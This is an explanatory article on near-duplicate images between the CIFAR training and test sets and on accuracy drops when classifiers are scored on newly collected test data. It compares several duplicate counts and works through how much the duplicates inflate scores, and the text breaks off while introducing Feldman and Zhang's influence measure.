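# Near-duplicate images in the CIFAR and ImageNet test sets and the accuracy drop on freshly collected test data

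## The datasets and what a test score is meant to measure

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "ship". For about a decade, researchers ranked programs for this task by the share of test images they classified correctly in a few public datasets, chiefly CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Two findings from 2019 affect how far those scores can be trusted. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set, the labelled images that programs learn from. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the steps used to make the originals, and existing programs lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on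 ImageNet. Duplicates explain only a little of this drop. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues estimate that they account for less than one point of a typical drop of about eight.

Nearly all the programs discussed here, usually called models or classifiers, are convolutional neural networks. These networks have many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a network, researchers run labelled images through it and adjust the parameters to reduce its mistakes.

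### Where the images came from

The CIFAR datasets are small, cleaned-up subsets of a much larger and messier collection called Tiny Images. To build it, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, searched for some 75,000 non-abstract nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, on seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and AltaVista. They downloaded about 97 million pictures over eight months, and 79,302,017 remained after they discarded blank images and repeats under the same word. They shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, which let the whole collection fit on one hard disk. Nobody checked the labels, so each picture kept the word used to find it. In a hand-labelled sample, only about 44% of the pictures that came after roughly the first hundred results for a word matched that word.

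Torralba and colleagues removed duplicates among the images found for each search word but not between words, because finding duplicates across so large a collection was hard. The search words came from WordNet, which contains many near-synonyms. When Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 cats back to their search words, they found "tabby", "tabby cat", "domestic cat" and "house cat" listed separately, and a search engine may well return the same photograph for several of these.

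Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both CIFAR datasets from this material. For CIFAR-10, they paid students to pick out the pictures that showed the object, then verified the labels themselves and removed near-duplicates by comparing images pixel by pixel. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 6,000 images each. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrower classes, such as maple trees and lawn mowers, with 600 images each, and shares no images with CIFAR-10. Each dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the CIFAR-10 test set contains exactly 1,000 randomly selected images from each class.

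A random split is normally the right choice, but it can separate duplicates that the cleaning missed, putting one copy in the training set and another in the test set. Suppose a CIFAR-10 test image has one duplicate in its class. Of the other 5,999 images in that class, 5,000 are training images, so there is about a five in six chance that the duplicate is in the training set.

Tiny Images is no longer available. Freeman, Torralba and Fergus withdrew it in mid-2020 in a letter on their MIT laboratory's website, as VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found racist and misogynistic slurs among its categories. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), the creators said the slurs came from the automatic use of WordNet nouns as search terms. They said the collection was too large and its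 pictures too small for inspection by hand to guarantee a clean version, and they asked people to delete their copies. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and the repaired CIFAR test sets of Barz and Denzler both took their new images from Tiny Images, so nobody can now repeat that work from an official copy.

Unlike CIFAR, ImageNet contains full-size photographs, typically around 500 by 400 pixels. The whole database holds more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 WordNet categories. Its creators collected candidates from search engines and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, judge whether each photograph showed its category. From 2010 the ImageNet team ran a yearly competition on part of the database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition in detail. The 2012 competition's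 dataset became the standard benchmark, and "ImageNet" in a paper's results usually means this dataset. It has 1,000 classes, one recorded label per image, 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

The organisers never published the labels of ImageNet's 100,000 test images. Teams had to send their predictions to a server, which accepted a limited number of submissions. The validation images came with labels, so researchers could test on them without limit. They used them both to develop models and to report results, so in practice the validation set serves as ImageNet's test set.

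Unlike the CIFAR training and test sets, which were split at random from one pool, ImageNet's training and validation images were collected separately. The training images came from the existing database. For validation and testing, the organisers announced on their competition page, ImageNet (2012), that they would collect 150,000 photographs and release a random 50,000 of these as the validation set. Recht and colleagues, relying on information from Alexander Berg, a co-author of the competition paper, report that the training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. Even on the original data, an ImageNet score therefore involves a small change of population between training and testing.

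### What a held-out score estimates

Nobody much cares how a classifier does on 10,000 particular photographs whose labels are already known. The interest lies in pictures that no one has yet shown it. Recht and colleagues put this in standard notation. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the population from which labelled images come, and let $f$ be a trained model. The quantity of interest is the model's error on that population,

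$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,],$$

which is the probability that the model gives the wrong class for an image $x$ with true label $y$ drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the whole population. What researchers can compute is the share of wrong answers on a finite test set $S$, written $L_S(f)$, and they use it as an estimate of $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$. A pollster reasons in the same way from a random sample of voters to the electorate.

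The estimate is sound if the test images are not in the training data and nobody chose the model based on its results on them.

A train-test duplicate violates the requirement that test images be new to the network. Most of the networks that Recht and colleagues tested fit their training images perfectly, so they have enough capacity to memorise individual images and their labels. If a test image of a frog has a near-duplicate in the training set, the network can label it correctly from memory, and a correct answer reached that way is no evidence that it can recognise frogs.

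A test image can benefit from a near-duplicate in the training set even if the two are not identical. Programmers routinely use data augmentation, which means training a network on altered copies of each image, shifted a little or with changed colours, so that it learns to ignore such differences. Barz and Denzler point out that many near-duplicates differ from the training images in these same ways, so they are in effect part of the augmented training set. They were most concerned about comparisons between models. Larger networks can memorise more, so when rival models differ by only one or two points, easily memorised test images could favour the larger one even if it generalises no better.

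Repeated tuning breaks the other condition, even when no test image enters the training data. A researcher trains a network, looks at the test score, changes a setting such as the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters), trains again, and publishes the version that scored best. If 100 networks would each classify exactly 90% of all new images correctly, their scores on a test set of 10,000 images would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If their mistakes were independent, the best of them would score about 90.75%, and the extra three-quarters of a point would vanish on new images. Real networks share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect of chance smaller, but selection also continues across laboratories, since each new paper tends to build on whatever scored well in the last. The resulting inflation is called adaptive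 overfitting. CIFAR-10 seems more likely to be affected, because experiments on its small images need less computation and so many more people could tune on it.

### Three gaps between an old score and a new one

If a new test set $S'$ gives a worse result than the old set $S$, a violation of either condition could be responsible, but so could a difference between the two sets of images. To keep the possibilities apart, Recht and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}'$ for the population behind the new test set and split the difference in error, for a single model, into three parts:

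$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

The equation always holds because the added terms cancel. Its terms are errors, so a fall in accuracy makes the left side negative. A version of VGG, a common network they tested, got 93.0% of the old CIFAR-10 test images right and 84.9% of the new ones. Its error rose from 7.0% to 15.1%, so the left side is −8.1 points.

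The adaptivity gap is a model's error on the old test images minus its error on the whole population they came from. If people have tuned models on the old images, the error on them is too low and the gap is negative.

The distribution gap is the difference between the model's error on the old population and its error on the new one. It is defined on whole populations, so it doesn't depend on which images happened to be sampled for a test set. The gap arises because two populations of photographs are never quite the same, however closely the second team follows the first team's procedure. Even a slightly stricter labeller changes which pictures are included. Recht and colleagues concede that image populations usually lack an exact definition, which makes it hard to argue that the two match.

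The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on the new population and its error on the images the researchers drew from it. The models existed before the new test set, so nobody could have tuned them on it, and the gap can come only from chance in which images were drawn.

This breakdown has no separate term for duplicates. Arithmetically, they fit best in the adaptivity gap, because Recht and colleagues describe training directly on the test set as the extreme case of that gap, and a duplicate in the training set amounts to training on one test image. In their analysis, though, they treat duplicates separately, as a difference between the test sets that may have arisen because they filtered the new images more strictly than the CIFAR team filtered the old ones.

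Only $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ can be measured, so one model's results cannot show how much of a drop comes from the adaptivity gap and how much from the distribution gap. The experiment would have been cleaner if the original teams had drawn two random test sets from one pool and kept one unused for several years, because the distribution gap would then be zero by construction. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserved test set for either dataset. The 100,000 ImageNet test images with private labels come fairly close, although competing teams could still query them through the server.

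A classifier that is right on 90% of all pictures will rarely get exactly 9,000 out of 10,000, because its score depends partly on which pictures are drawn. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval, meaning a range computed by a method that captures the true accuracy 95 times in 100, extends at most about one percentage point to either side of the measured score. That maximum occurs at 50% accuracy, and at 90% the interval extends about 0.6 points. Even a 99.99% interval extends no more than two points, so chance cannot account for a fall of 11 points on 10,000 new ImageNet images. The interval covers only the chance involved in drawing the images, and it would be just as narrow for a test set made up entirely of duplicates.

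### Accuracy, error, points and percentages

Accuracy is the share of test images a model classifies correctly, and error is the share it gets wrong, so 95% accuracy is the same result as 5% error. ImageNet results are usually reported as top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the recorded label is among the model's first five guesses.

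Changes in these figures are easy to misread because authors state them either in percentage points or relative to the original figure. Barz and Denzler trained ResNet-110, a widely used 110-layer network, and measured its error on the original CIFAR-10 test set and on ciFAIR-10, their version with the duplicated test images replaced. The error was 5.26% on the first and 5.77% on the second, a rise of 0.51 percentage points, or 9.7% of the original error. The network's accuracy fell from 94.74% to 94.23%, a relative fall of only about 0.5%.

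In their abstract, Barz and Denzler report a drop in accuracy of 9% to 14% relative to the original performance. These percentages are relative increases in error. On CIFAR-10 they correspond to a loss of about half a percentage point or less, so a model with 95% accuracy would not fall to about 85%. The same loss in points is a larger relative increase in error for a more accurate model. The most accurate CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 98.4%, so losing one point would increase its errors by over 60%.

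## How near-duplicates were found in CIFAR, and how many there are

Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 before they released it, but Barz and Denzler later found 286 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Recht and colleagues searched in a different way and found about 800. In CIFAR-100, Barz and Denzler found 891.

### Why duplicates survived the cleaning

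Copies got into CIFAR because Torralba and colleagues removed repeats within each search word but not between words, and some of the words were near-synonyms. In CIFAR-10, this is true of the search words for frogs as well as cats. Recht and colleagues list the 25 most common search words for each class, and the frog list includes three animals under both their common and Latin names: "american toad" and "bufo americanus", "bullfrog" and "rana catesbeiana", and "natterjack" and "bufo calamita". It also includes "toad", "bufo" and "toad frog".

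Copies of a photograph on the web often differ because one site crops it and another brightens it. Tiny Images then squeezed every picture into a 32 by 32 pixel square, so a cropped copy could also end up stretched.

The CIFAR team's filter was poorly suited to such copies. It compared images by pixel distance, also called $\ell_2$ distance. A CIFAR image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of its 1,024 pixels, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The distance between images $a$ and $b$ is

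$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3072} (a_i - b_i)^2}.$$

Pixel distance works very well for identical copies, but badly once a copy has moved slightly. Recht and colleagues used it to trace every CIFAR-10 image back to Tiny Images, where each had a match at distance zero. But if a picture whose left half is black and right half white is shifted sideways by one pixel, a column of 32 pixels flips from one extreme to the other, and the distance is about 2,500. Two pictures of different small aeroplanes against the same grey sky are only about 1,100 apart if each plane covers 20 pixels, differs from the sky by 100 levels, and doesn't overlap the other. A cut-off loose enough to remove the shifted copy would also remove one of the two aeroplane pictures.

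The team drew the test set at random after this filtering, so by chance some of the pairs it missed ended up with one image in the training set and the other in the test set.

### How Barz and Denzler searched

Barz and Denzler wanted a measure of distance between images that crops and colour shifts would barely affect. They trained a small convolutional network on the training images of each dataset, using data augmentation so that it would respond similarly to altered versions of the same picture.

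They were not interested in the class the network predicted. They took the numbers it produces one step earlier, at a stage called global average pooling. By that point the network has turned a picture into a stack of maps, each showing how strongly some visual pattern appears in each part of the image. Pooling replaces each map with its average, which discards most of the information about where the pattern was. The averages form a list called a feature vector, and Barz and Denzler scaled every vector to length 1. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

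$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so ordering pairs by straight-line distance gives the same result as ordering them by angle, the usual measure in image search.

For each of the 10,000 test images they then found the training image with the closest feature vector. They could have called every pair below some distance a duplicate, but they expected too many false alarms. Instead, an annotator went through the pairs by eye, starting with the closest. The screen showed both images, their distance and a picture of the differences pixel by pixel. The annotator put each pair into one of four categories:

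- **Exact duplicate:** almost all pixels are approximately identical.
- **Near-duplicate:** both images come from the same camera shot, though someone may have shifted the colours, moved the picture or rescaled it.
- **Very similar:** the contents differ, but a viewer notices only at second glance.
- **Different:** everything else.

Barz and Denzler use "duplicate" for all of the first three, so their totals include some pairs of different photographs.

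A single annotator sorted the pairs, and Barz and Denzler say in the 2020 journal version that it was Barz. We therefore can't tell how often a second person would have sorted the pairs differently. This matters most for the "very similar" category, which depends on what someone notices at a glance.

The annotator stopped once he had marked 20 pairs in a row as different. This saves a lot of work, but it can end the search too early and leave duplicates further down the list uncounted. If he reaches a stretch where one pair in 20 is still a duplicate, the chance that the next 20 pairs are all different is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and he would stop after about 36 pairs on average.

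Barz and Denzler also looked for duplicates within the test set, because a test picture that appears twice counts twice in the score. They did not search within the training set. Duplicates there give some pictures extra weight during training, but they don't distort the comparison between models.

### What they counted

| Test images with a duplicate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| in the training set | 286 | 891 |
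| within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total | 325 (3.25%) | 995 (about 10%) |

The commonly quoted figures, 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100, count test images with duplicates in either the training set or the test set itself. In their abstract, Barz and Denzler describe all of these images as having duplicates in the training set, but the shares for the training set alone are 2.9% and 8.9%. Their ciFAIR web page describes the totals correctly.

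The split between the two rows is roughly what chance would produce. If duplicates come in pairs and the images are split at random, a pair is about ten times as likely to have one image in each set as to have both in the test set. Given 286 duplicates across the two sets in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100, chance would give about 29 and 89 pairs within the test sets, slightly fewer than the 39 and 104 that Barz and Denzler found. By the same reasoning, a rough estimate for the training sets is 700 duplicate pairs in CIFAR-10 and 2,200 in CIFAR-100.

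The vast majority of duplicates in both datasets are near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 has no exact duplicates, which is consistent with a pixel filter that caught identical copies but missed altered ones. CIFAR-100 has some, and Barz and Denzler suspect that its makers skipped the filtering step they had applied to CIFAR-10.

Among the CIFAR-10 classes, frogs have the most duplicates, with 59, followed by automobiles (55), airplanes (47) and deer (40). Trucks have 14 and cats 11. (The ten classes add up to 308, which matches neither 286 nor 325, and Barz and Denzler do not explain the difference.) Overlapping search words can't fully explain the differences between classes, because cats have the fewest duplicates despite the many synonyms on their list. The supply of distinct photographs probably matters too. The web has plenty of cat pictures, but the most common search word for airplanes was "stealth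 bomber" and the third most common "stealth fighter", and there may be far fewer different photographs of those.

CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so each near-duplicate is a much larger share of its class than in CIFAR-10. Cockroaches have the most, with 33. Oranges have 29, lawn mowers 28, and apples and skunks 26 each. Only bowls, buses and forests have none.

Barz and Denzler mainly attribute the difference between the datasets to CIFAR-100's narrower classes. They suppose that it is easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 different pictures of maple trees. The missing filter can explain the exact duplicates but probably not much more, since most of the duplicates are altered copies of the kind that got past the filter in CIFAR-10. The narrow-class explanation covers more of the duplicates, but Barz and Denzler did not test it, and it does not fit every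 class. Maple trees have 17 duplicates, while bowls, hardly a broader category, have none.

### The count of about 800

The first and larger estimate for CIFAR-10 comes from *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018). While checking that their new test images didn't resemble the old ones, the researchers noticed pairs within the original dataset that they would have rejected as too similar. They searched the original test set against the training set and found that about 800 test images, or 8%, had near-duplicates there.

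They too started from computed neighbours and finished by eye, but they used no trained network. For every test image they looked at the ten nearest training images by pixel distance and the ten nearest by SSIM, the structural similarity index. SSIM compares two pictures through small windows $x$ and $y$ at the same position in each:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

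Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance (a measure of contrast) and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1. Brightening a whole picture changes the averages but not the variances or the covariance, so SSIM is less sensitive to it than pixel distance is.

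Both measures still compare pixels position by position, so a shifted copy may not come first in either list. Looking at ten neighbours from each list partly makes up for this, because the reviewer still sees a copy that ranks seventh. But it also means more work, since the reviewer has to compare each test image with up to 20 training images, or up to 200,000 pairs in all. Barz and Denzler had at most 10,000 pairs and stopped before the end.

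Recht and colleagues counted two images as near-duplicates if they showed the same object in the same pose, even if the images differed in zoom or colour scale, or one was stretched in one direction or slightly shifted. They did not count pairs in which the object was rotated or had changed pose. They report neither a breakdown by type nor any measure of agreement between reviewers.

As written, neither criterion is simply looser than the other. Two photographs of a parked car taken a second apart satisfy Recht and colleagues' rule but are not near-duplicates by Barz and Denzler's definition, because they come from different shots. Barz and Denzler would probably still have counted them, as "very similar". If both teams had looked at the same pairs, their totals might have been similar, which suggests that part of the gap comes from how each team searched.

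The purpose of each search may also have affected what reviewers called a duplicate. Recht and colleagues were keeping duplicates out of a new test set and had plenty of spare candidates, so they lost little by wrongly rejecting an image. Barz and Denzler replaced every duplicate they flagged, so a wrong call would have swapped a legitimate test image for a new one. Recht and colleagues therefore had more reason to call a doubtful pair a duplicate.

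### Duplicates left in the cleaned test sets

ciFAIR offers a check on the first search. It keeps every test image that Barz and Denzler did not flag, so a duplicate found there is most likely one they missed. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Whitton (2025), in *Watertight Data Splits*, a research poster, reported 192 duplicated test images in ciFAIR-10 besides the pairs pictured on the poster. The poster gives 482 known duplicates for CIFAR-10, which implies 196 new ones on top of the original 286. That is a rise of more than two-thirds and brings the share of the test set to 4.8%. In ciFAIR-100 the poster lists only 32 besides those pictured, about 4% more than the original 891.

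If all 196 are among the 800 that Recht and colleagues counted, missed pairs account for nearly two-fifths of the gap between the two counts for CIFAR-10. Neither the poster nor the earlier papers compare the lists image by image, so this overlap is only a guess.

The stopping rule may explain why so many more duplicates turned up in CIFAR-100 than in CIFAR-10. Duplicates are more common in CIFAR-100, so the annotator gets further down the list before seeing 20 "different" pairs in a row. Whitton may also have searched CIFAR-100 less thoroughly.

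For the first round of labelling, Whitton used several similarity measures, including SSIM and the perceptual hash, which reduces a picture to a short string of bits and counts how many bits differ between two pictures. None of the measures was fully accurate. Whitton's definition of a duplicate is wider than the earlier ones. It includes rotated copies, which Recht and colleagues excluded, and pairs similar enough for both a person and the measures to identify as duplicates. Because this definition depends on the measures, it cannot be used to find out which duplicates they fail to detect.

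To remove most of the human work, Whitton trained a Siamese network, which takes two images and estimates the probability that they are the same. The 482 known duplicates were too few to train on, so Whitton made 4,000 synthetic ones. A network trained this way learns the alterations its makers chose to include, which may differ from those that photographs undergo on the web. The poster listed two things as "coming soon": ciFAIRer, a dataset with the additional duplicates replaced, and a comparison of network architectures on CIFAR, ciFAIR and ciFAIRer. Neither the dataset nor a paper seems to have appeared by December 2026.

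### Why no single count is final

Two other audits from 2025 left CIFAR out, but they measured how much a search can miss. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) compared images using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and relied on a similarity threshold with no person checking each pair. To test the method, they altered 5,000 photographs and searched for the originals. At the threshold they chose for near-identical images, the method recognised every unaltered copy but only 16% of the altered ones. Some alterations, such as inverted colours or a 135-degree rotation, were harsher than anything likely to happen to a picture on the web, so the method probably misses a smaller share of ordinary near-duplicates.

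Ramos and colleagues set the threshold high to keep false alarms down to about two in every ten million pairs. CIFAR's 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images make 500 million pairs, so the same rate would produce about 100 false alarms, more than a third as many as the 286 duplicates that Barz and Denzler found in CIFAR-10. This supports Barz and Denzler's decision to inspect pairs by hand.

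Human inspection can only confirm duplicates among the pairs that people are shown. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for tools that clean image datasets, tested for this problem. Its original candidate pairs came from one network, DINO, which learned from images without labels. Three experts later judged 450 additional pairs, including 150 proposed by a second network that had learned from labelled images. A majority of the experts confirmed 26 of those 150 as near-duplicates. Across the whole audit, 17 confirmed duplicates were new to the benchmark.

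Barz and Denzler also depended on one network, and they showed the annotator only its first choice for each test image. If that choice was a different frog in a similar pose, the annotator never saw a true copy ranked second. Their count of 286 is therefore best read as a lower bound for CIFAR-10. The figure of 800 comes from a wider search, but it also counts separate photographs of the same object, so it does not measure how many test images come from the same camera shot as a training image. Both figures lead to an estimated effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy of around half a percentage point.

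## How much duplicates raise a CIFAR score

A duplicate raises a network's score only if the network would have misclassified that image without the copy. This is rare on CIFAR-10, because modern networks classify about 95% of the test images correctly. Removing the duplicates lowers a typical CIFAR-10 score by 0.15 percentage points using Barz and Denzler's count of 286, or by 0.6 points using Recht and colleagues' count of about 800. CIFAR-100 has more duplicates and networks make more mistakes on it, so removing its duplicates lowers the score by over two points.

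### The formula

Suppose a share $d$ of the test images have a duplicate in the training set. Write $A_{\text{dup}}$ for a network's accuracy on those images and $A_{\text{clean}}$ for its accuracy on the rest. The measured accuracy $A$ is the weighted average of the two:

$$A = (1-d)\,A_{\text{clean}} + d\,A_{\text{dup}}.$$

Subtracting $A_{\text{clean}}$ from both sides gives the inflation, meaning the number of points that the duplicates add to the score:

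$$A - A_{\text{clean}} = d\,(A_{\text{dup}} - A_{\text{clean}}).$$

Recht and colleagues worked this out for a network with a measured accuracy of 93%, which is typical of the VGG and ResNet families. They set $d$ to 8%, the share of duplicates they had counted, and assumed that the network gets every duplicate right. Most of their classifiers did score between 99% and 100% on the duplicates. Solving $0.93 = 0.92\,A_{\text{clean}} + 0.08$ gives a clean accuracy of 92.4%, so the duplicates added about 0.6 points. Such networks lost 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10.1, the new test set that the same team built from Tiny Images.

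If duplicates make up a fraction $d$ of the test set and a network classifies them all correctly, its error on the clean images is its measured error divided by $1-d$. With $d$ at 8%, the error rises by a relative 8.7%. This adds 0.14 points for the best CIFAR-10 model Recht and colleagues tested, which scored 98.4%, and at most 1.25 points for one that scored 85.6%. On CIFAR-10.1, the accuracy of these two models fell by 2.9 and 12.5 points. For duplicates alone to explain a VGG network's fall from 93.0% to 84.9%, they would have to make up 54% of the original test set.

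*Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of product photographs collected from the web, found that a random split by filename left 60.5% of the test images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set. The network scored 43.8% on those images and 28.7% on the rest, so the duplicates raised its overall score by an estimated nine points.

Under the formula, the inflation can also be negative. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of a prototype for oral health screening, found that 17% of the test images had near-duplicates in the training set, yet the detector scored lower on these images (0.660) than on the rest (0.772). Removing the duplicates left the overall score almost unchanged. The duplicated images may have been harder, since they held about nine labelled objects each, against six in the others. More than half of the copies were also mirrored or rotated.

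The formula compares two groups of images that can differ in more than whether they have a copy in the training set. Isolating the effect of the copies would require testing the network on the duplicated images after training it without those copies.

### What ciFAIR measured

Barz and Denzler chose the replacement images for ciFAIR by comparing each candidate by eye with its three nearest neighbours in the existing training and test sets, and accepted it only if it duplicated none of them. For CIFAR-10 they followed the instructions that Krizhevsky's team had given its student labellers. Nobody had published instructions for CIFAR-100, so they inferred the rules from the images. CIFAR-100 contains some line drawings, cartoons and pictures with several objects of the same class, which CIFAR-10 excluded, and they accepted some of these.

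They found no pretrained CIFAR models for their six chosen architectures, so they trained their own, using the original code where it existed. The table gives the error on each test set, the rise in percentage points and, in brackets, the rise relative to the original error. The parameter counts come from the ciFAIR web page.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | Rise | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 | Rise |
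|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 0.51 (9.7%) | 26.05% | 29.24% | 3.19 (12.3%) |
| Plain-11 | 3.4 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 0.52 (8.8%) | 27.82% | 31.34% | 3.52 (12.7%) |
| DenseNet-BC | 25.2 | 3.90% | 4.20% | 0.30 (7.7%) | 18.62% | 21.02% | 2.40 (12.9%) |
| PyramidNet-272 | 26.6 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 0.42 (11.7%) | 17.05% | 19.38% | 2.33 (13.7%) |
| ResNeXt-29 | 34.5 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 0.39 (11.0%) | 18.38% | 20.84% | 2.46 (13.4%) |
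| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 0.36 (9.3%) | 18.95% | 21.48% | 2.53 (13.4%) |

Barz and Denzler report that error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The smallest relative rise in error, 7.7%, is below the 9% to 14% range given in their abstract. Relative to their original accuracy, the networks lost 0.3% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and 3% to 5% on CIFAR-100.

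The order of the six networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only Wide ResNet and DenseNet changed places. Wide ResNet made 389 mistakes on the original 10,000 test images and DenseNet made 390, while on ciFAIR-10 they made 425 and 420. These differences are too small to say that either network is better.

### Why the ciFAIR gap overstates the effect

The rise in error on ciFAIR reflects both the loss of the easy duplicates and the difficulty of the images that replaced them. ciFAIR-10 replaces 3.25% of the test images. Deleting those images without replacing them would raise a network's error by at most 3.4% in relative terms, even if the network had classified all of them correctly. The error of all six networks rose by at least 7.7%. On CIFAR-100 the limit is 11%, and the smallest rise was 12.3%. For every network in the table, the new images must therefore be harder than the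 ones that Barz and Denzler kept.

The two parts can be separated for ResNet-110 because Barz and Denzler report its error on the test images that have a duplicate in the training set, which is 0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100. They don't report the results below, which are calculated from their published figures.

On CIFAR-10 the network made 526 mistakes in 10,000, none of them on the 286 duplicates. Without those images its error is 526 out of 9,714, or 5.4%. On CIFAR-100 it made 2,605 mistakes, about 26 of them on the 891 duplicates, which leaves 2,579 out of 9,109, or 28.3%. Removing the duplicates raises the error by about 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. On ciFAIR, which replaces the duplicates with other images, the error rose by 0.51 and 3.19 points. Duplicates account for less than a third of the CIFAR-10 rise and about 70% of the CIFAR-100 rise, and harder replacement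 images account for the rest.

The same figures can be used to estimate how hard the new images are. ResNet-110 made 577 mistakes on ciFAIR-10. If it had about the usual error on the 39 images that have a duplicate only within the test set, roughly 53 of those mistakes fell on the 325 replacements. That is an error of 16%, three times its error on the images that stayed. For CIFAR-100, the error is about 38% on the replacements and 28% on the images that stayed.

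These estimates have some weak points, though none could plausibly close the gap between 16% and 5.4%. With only 325 replacements, chance could move the 16% by about four points either way. Nobody has published the network's errors on the 39 and 104 within-test duplicates. If it got all of them right, the replacement errors would be slightly lower, at just under 16% and 35%, and if it got unusually many wrong, they would be higher. The duplicates also come disproportionately from certain classes, such as frogs and automobiles, so if each replacement belongs to the same class as the image it replaced, the replacements have a different mix of classes from the rest of the test set. Errors by class would show how much this matters.

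Recht and colleagues' results support the estimate. Their ResNet-110 had an error of 14.8% on CIFAR-10.1, and their Wide ResNet-28-10 had 10.3%. The same calculation for Barz and Denzler's Wide ResNet gives at least 11% on the ciFAIR replacements. The two teams separately picked new images from Tiny Images, and the same two architectures had about the same error rates on both sets. The difficulty is therefore unlikely to come from how one team chose its images, which suggests that most of the ciFAIR-10 gap has the same cause as the CIFAR-10.1 drop.

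The best estimate of how much duplicates raise a CIFAR-10 score therefore depends mostly on how many duplicates are counted. For ResNet-110, the estimate is 0.15 points with Barz and Denzler's count of 286. It is about 0.27 points with Whitton's 482 and 0.46 with Recht and colleagues' 800, if the network also classifies all the duplicates in those larger counts correctly.

### Why networks get duplicates right

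A network that fits its training images, and has learned through data augmentation to ignore small changes, will usually classify near-duplicates of them correctly too. Fitting the training images takes surprisingly little capacity. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained small convolutional networks of eight widths on CIFAR-10, and networks across a broad range of widths could fit the true labels. When the labels were random, so that a network could only memorise them, it needed more capacity as the training set grew. Real labels are easier to fit because most images resemble others in their class, so the network has to store something specific only for the exceptions.

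A network can memorise an image without copying its label to every vaguely similar image. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on the test images. If each had copied the label of the closest training image by some shared measure of similarity, they would have agreed on the test images too. Attri and Guth did not examine near-duplicates separately.

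A copy in the training set raises the score only if the network would otherwise have got the test image wrong. If the duplicated images are about as hard as the others, then without the copies ResNet-110 would have missed about 15 of the 286 duplicates in CIFAR-10 and about 250 of the 891 in CIFAR-100. With the copies, it missed none in CIFAR-10 and 26 in CIFAR-100. So the copies corrected roughly 15 answers in CIFAR-10 and 225 in CIFAR-100.

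### Removing the matching training images

That calculation depends on an assumption about how hard the duplicated images are. An experiment on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet avoided the assumption by training networks with and without particular images.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tests a theory from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The theory assumes that natural image collections have a "long tail", meaning that a large share of the pictures belong to individually rare kinds. The training set may contain only one example of such a kind. Memorising it improves a network's accuracy on test images of the same kind, but during training nothing distinguishes it from an outlier or a wrongly labelled picture. To do well on rare kinds, the network therefore has to memorise useless outliers and wrongly labelled pictures too.

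To test this, Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of each training image $i$ on each test image $j$:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[\,j \text{ right} \mid i \text{ in training}\,] - \Pr[\,j \text{ right} \mid i \text{ left out}\,].$$

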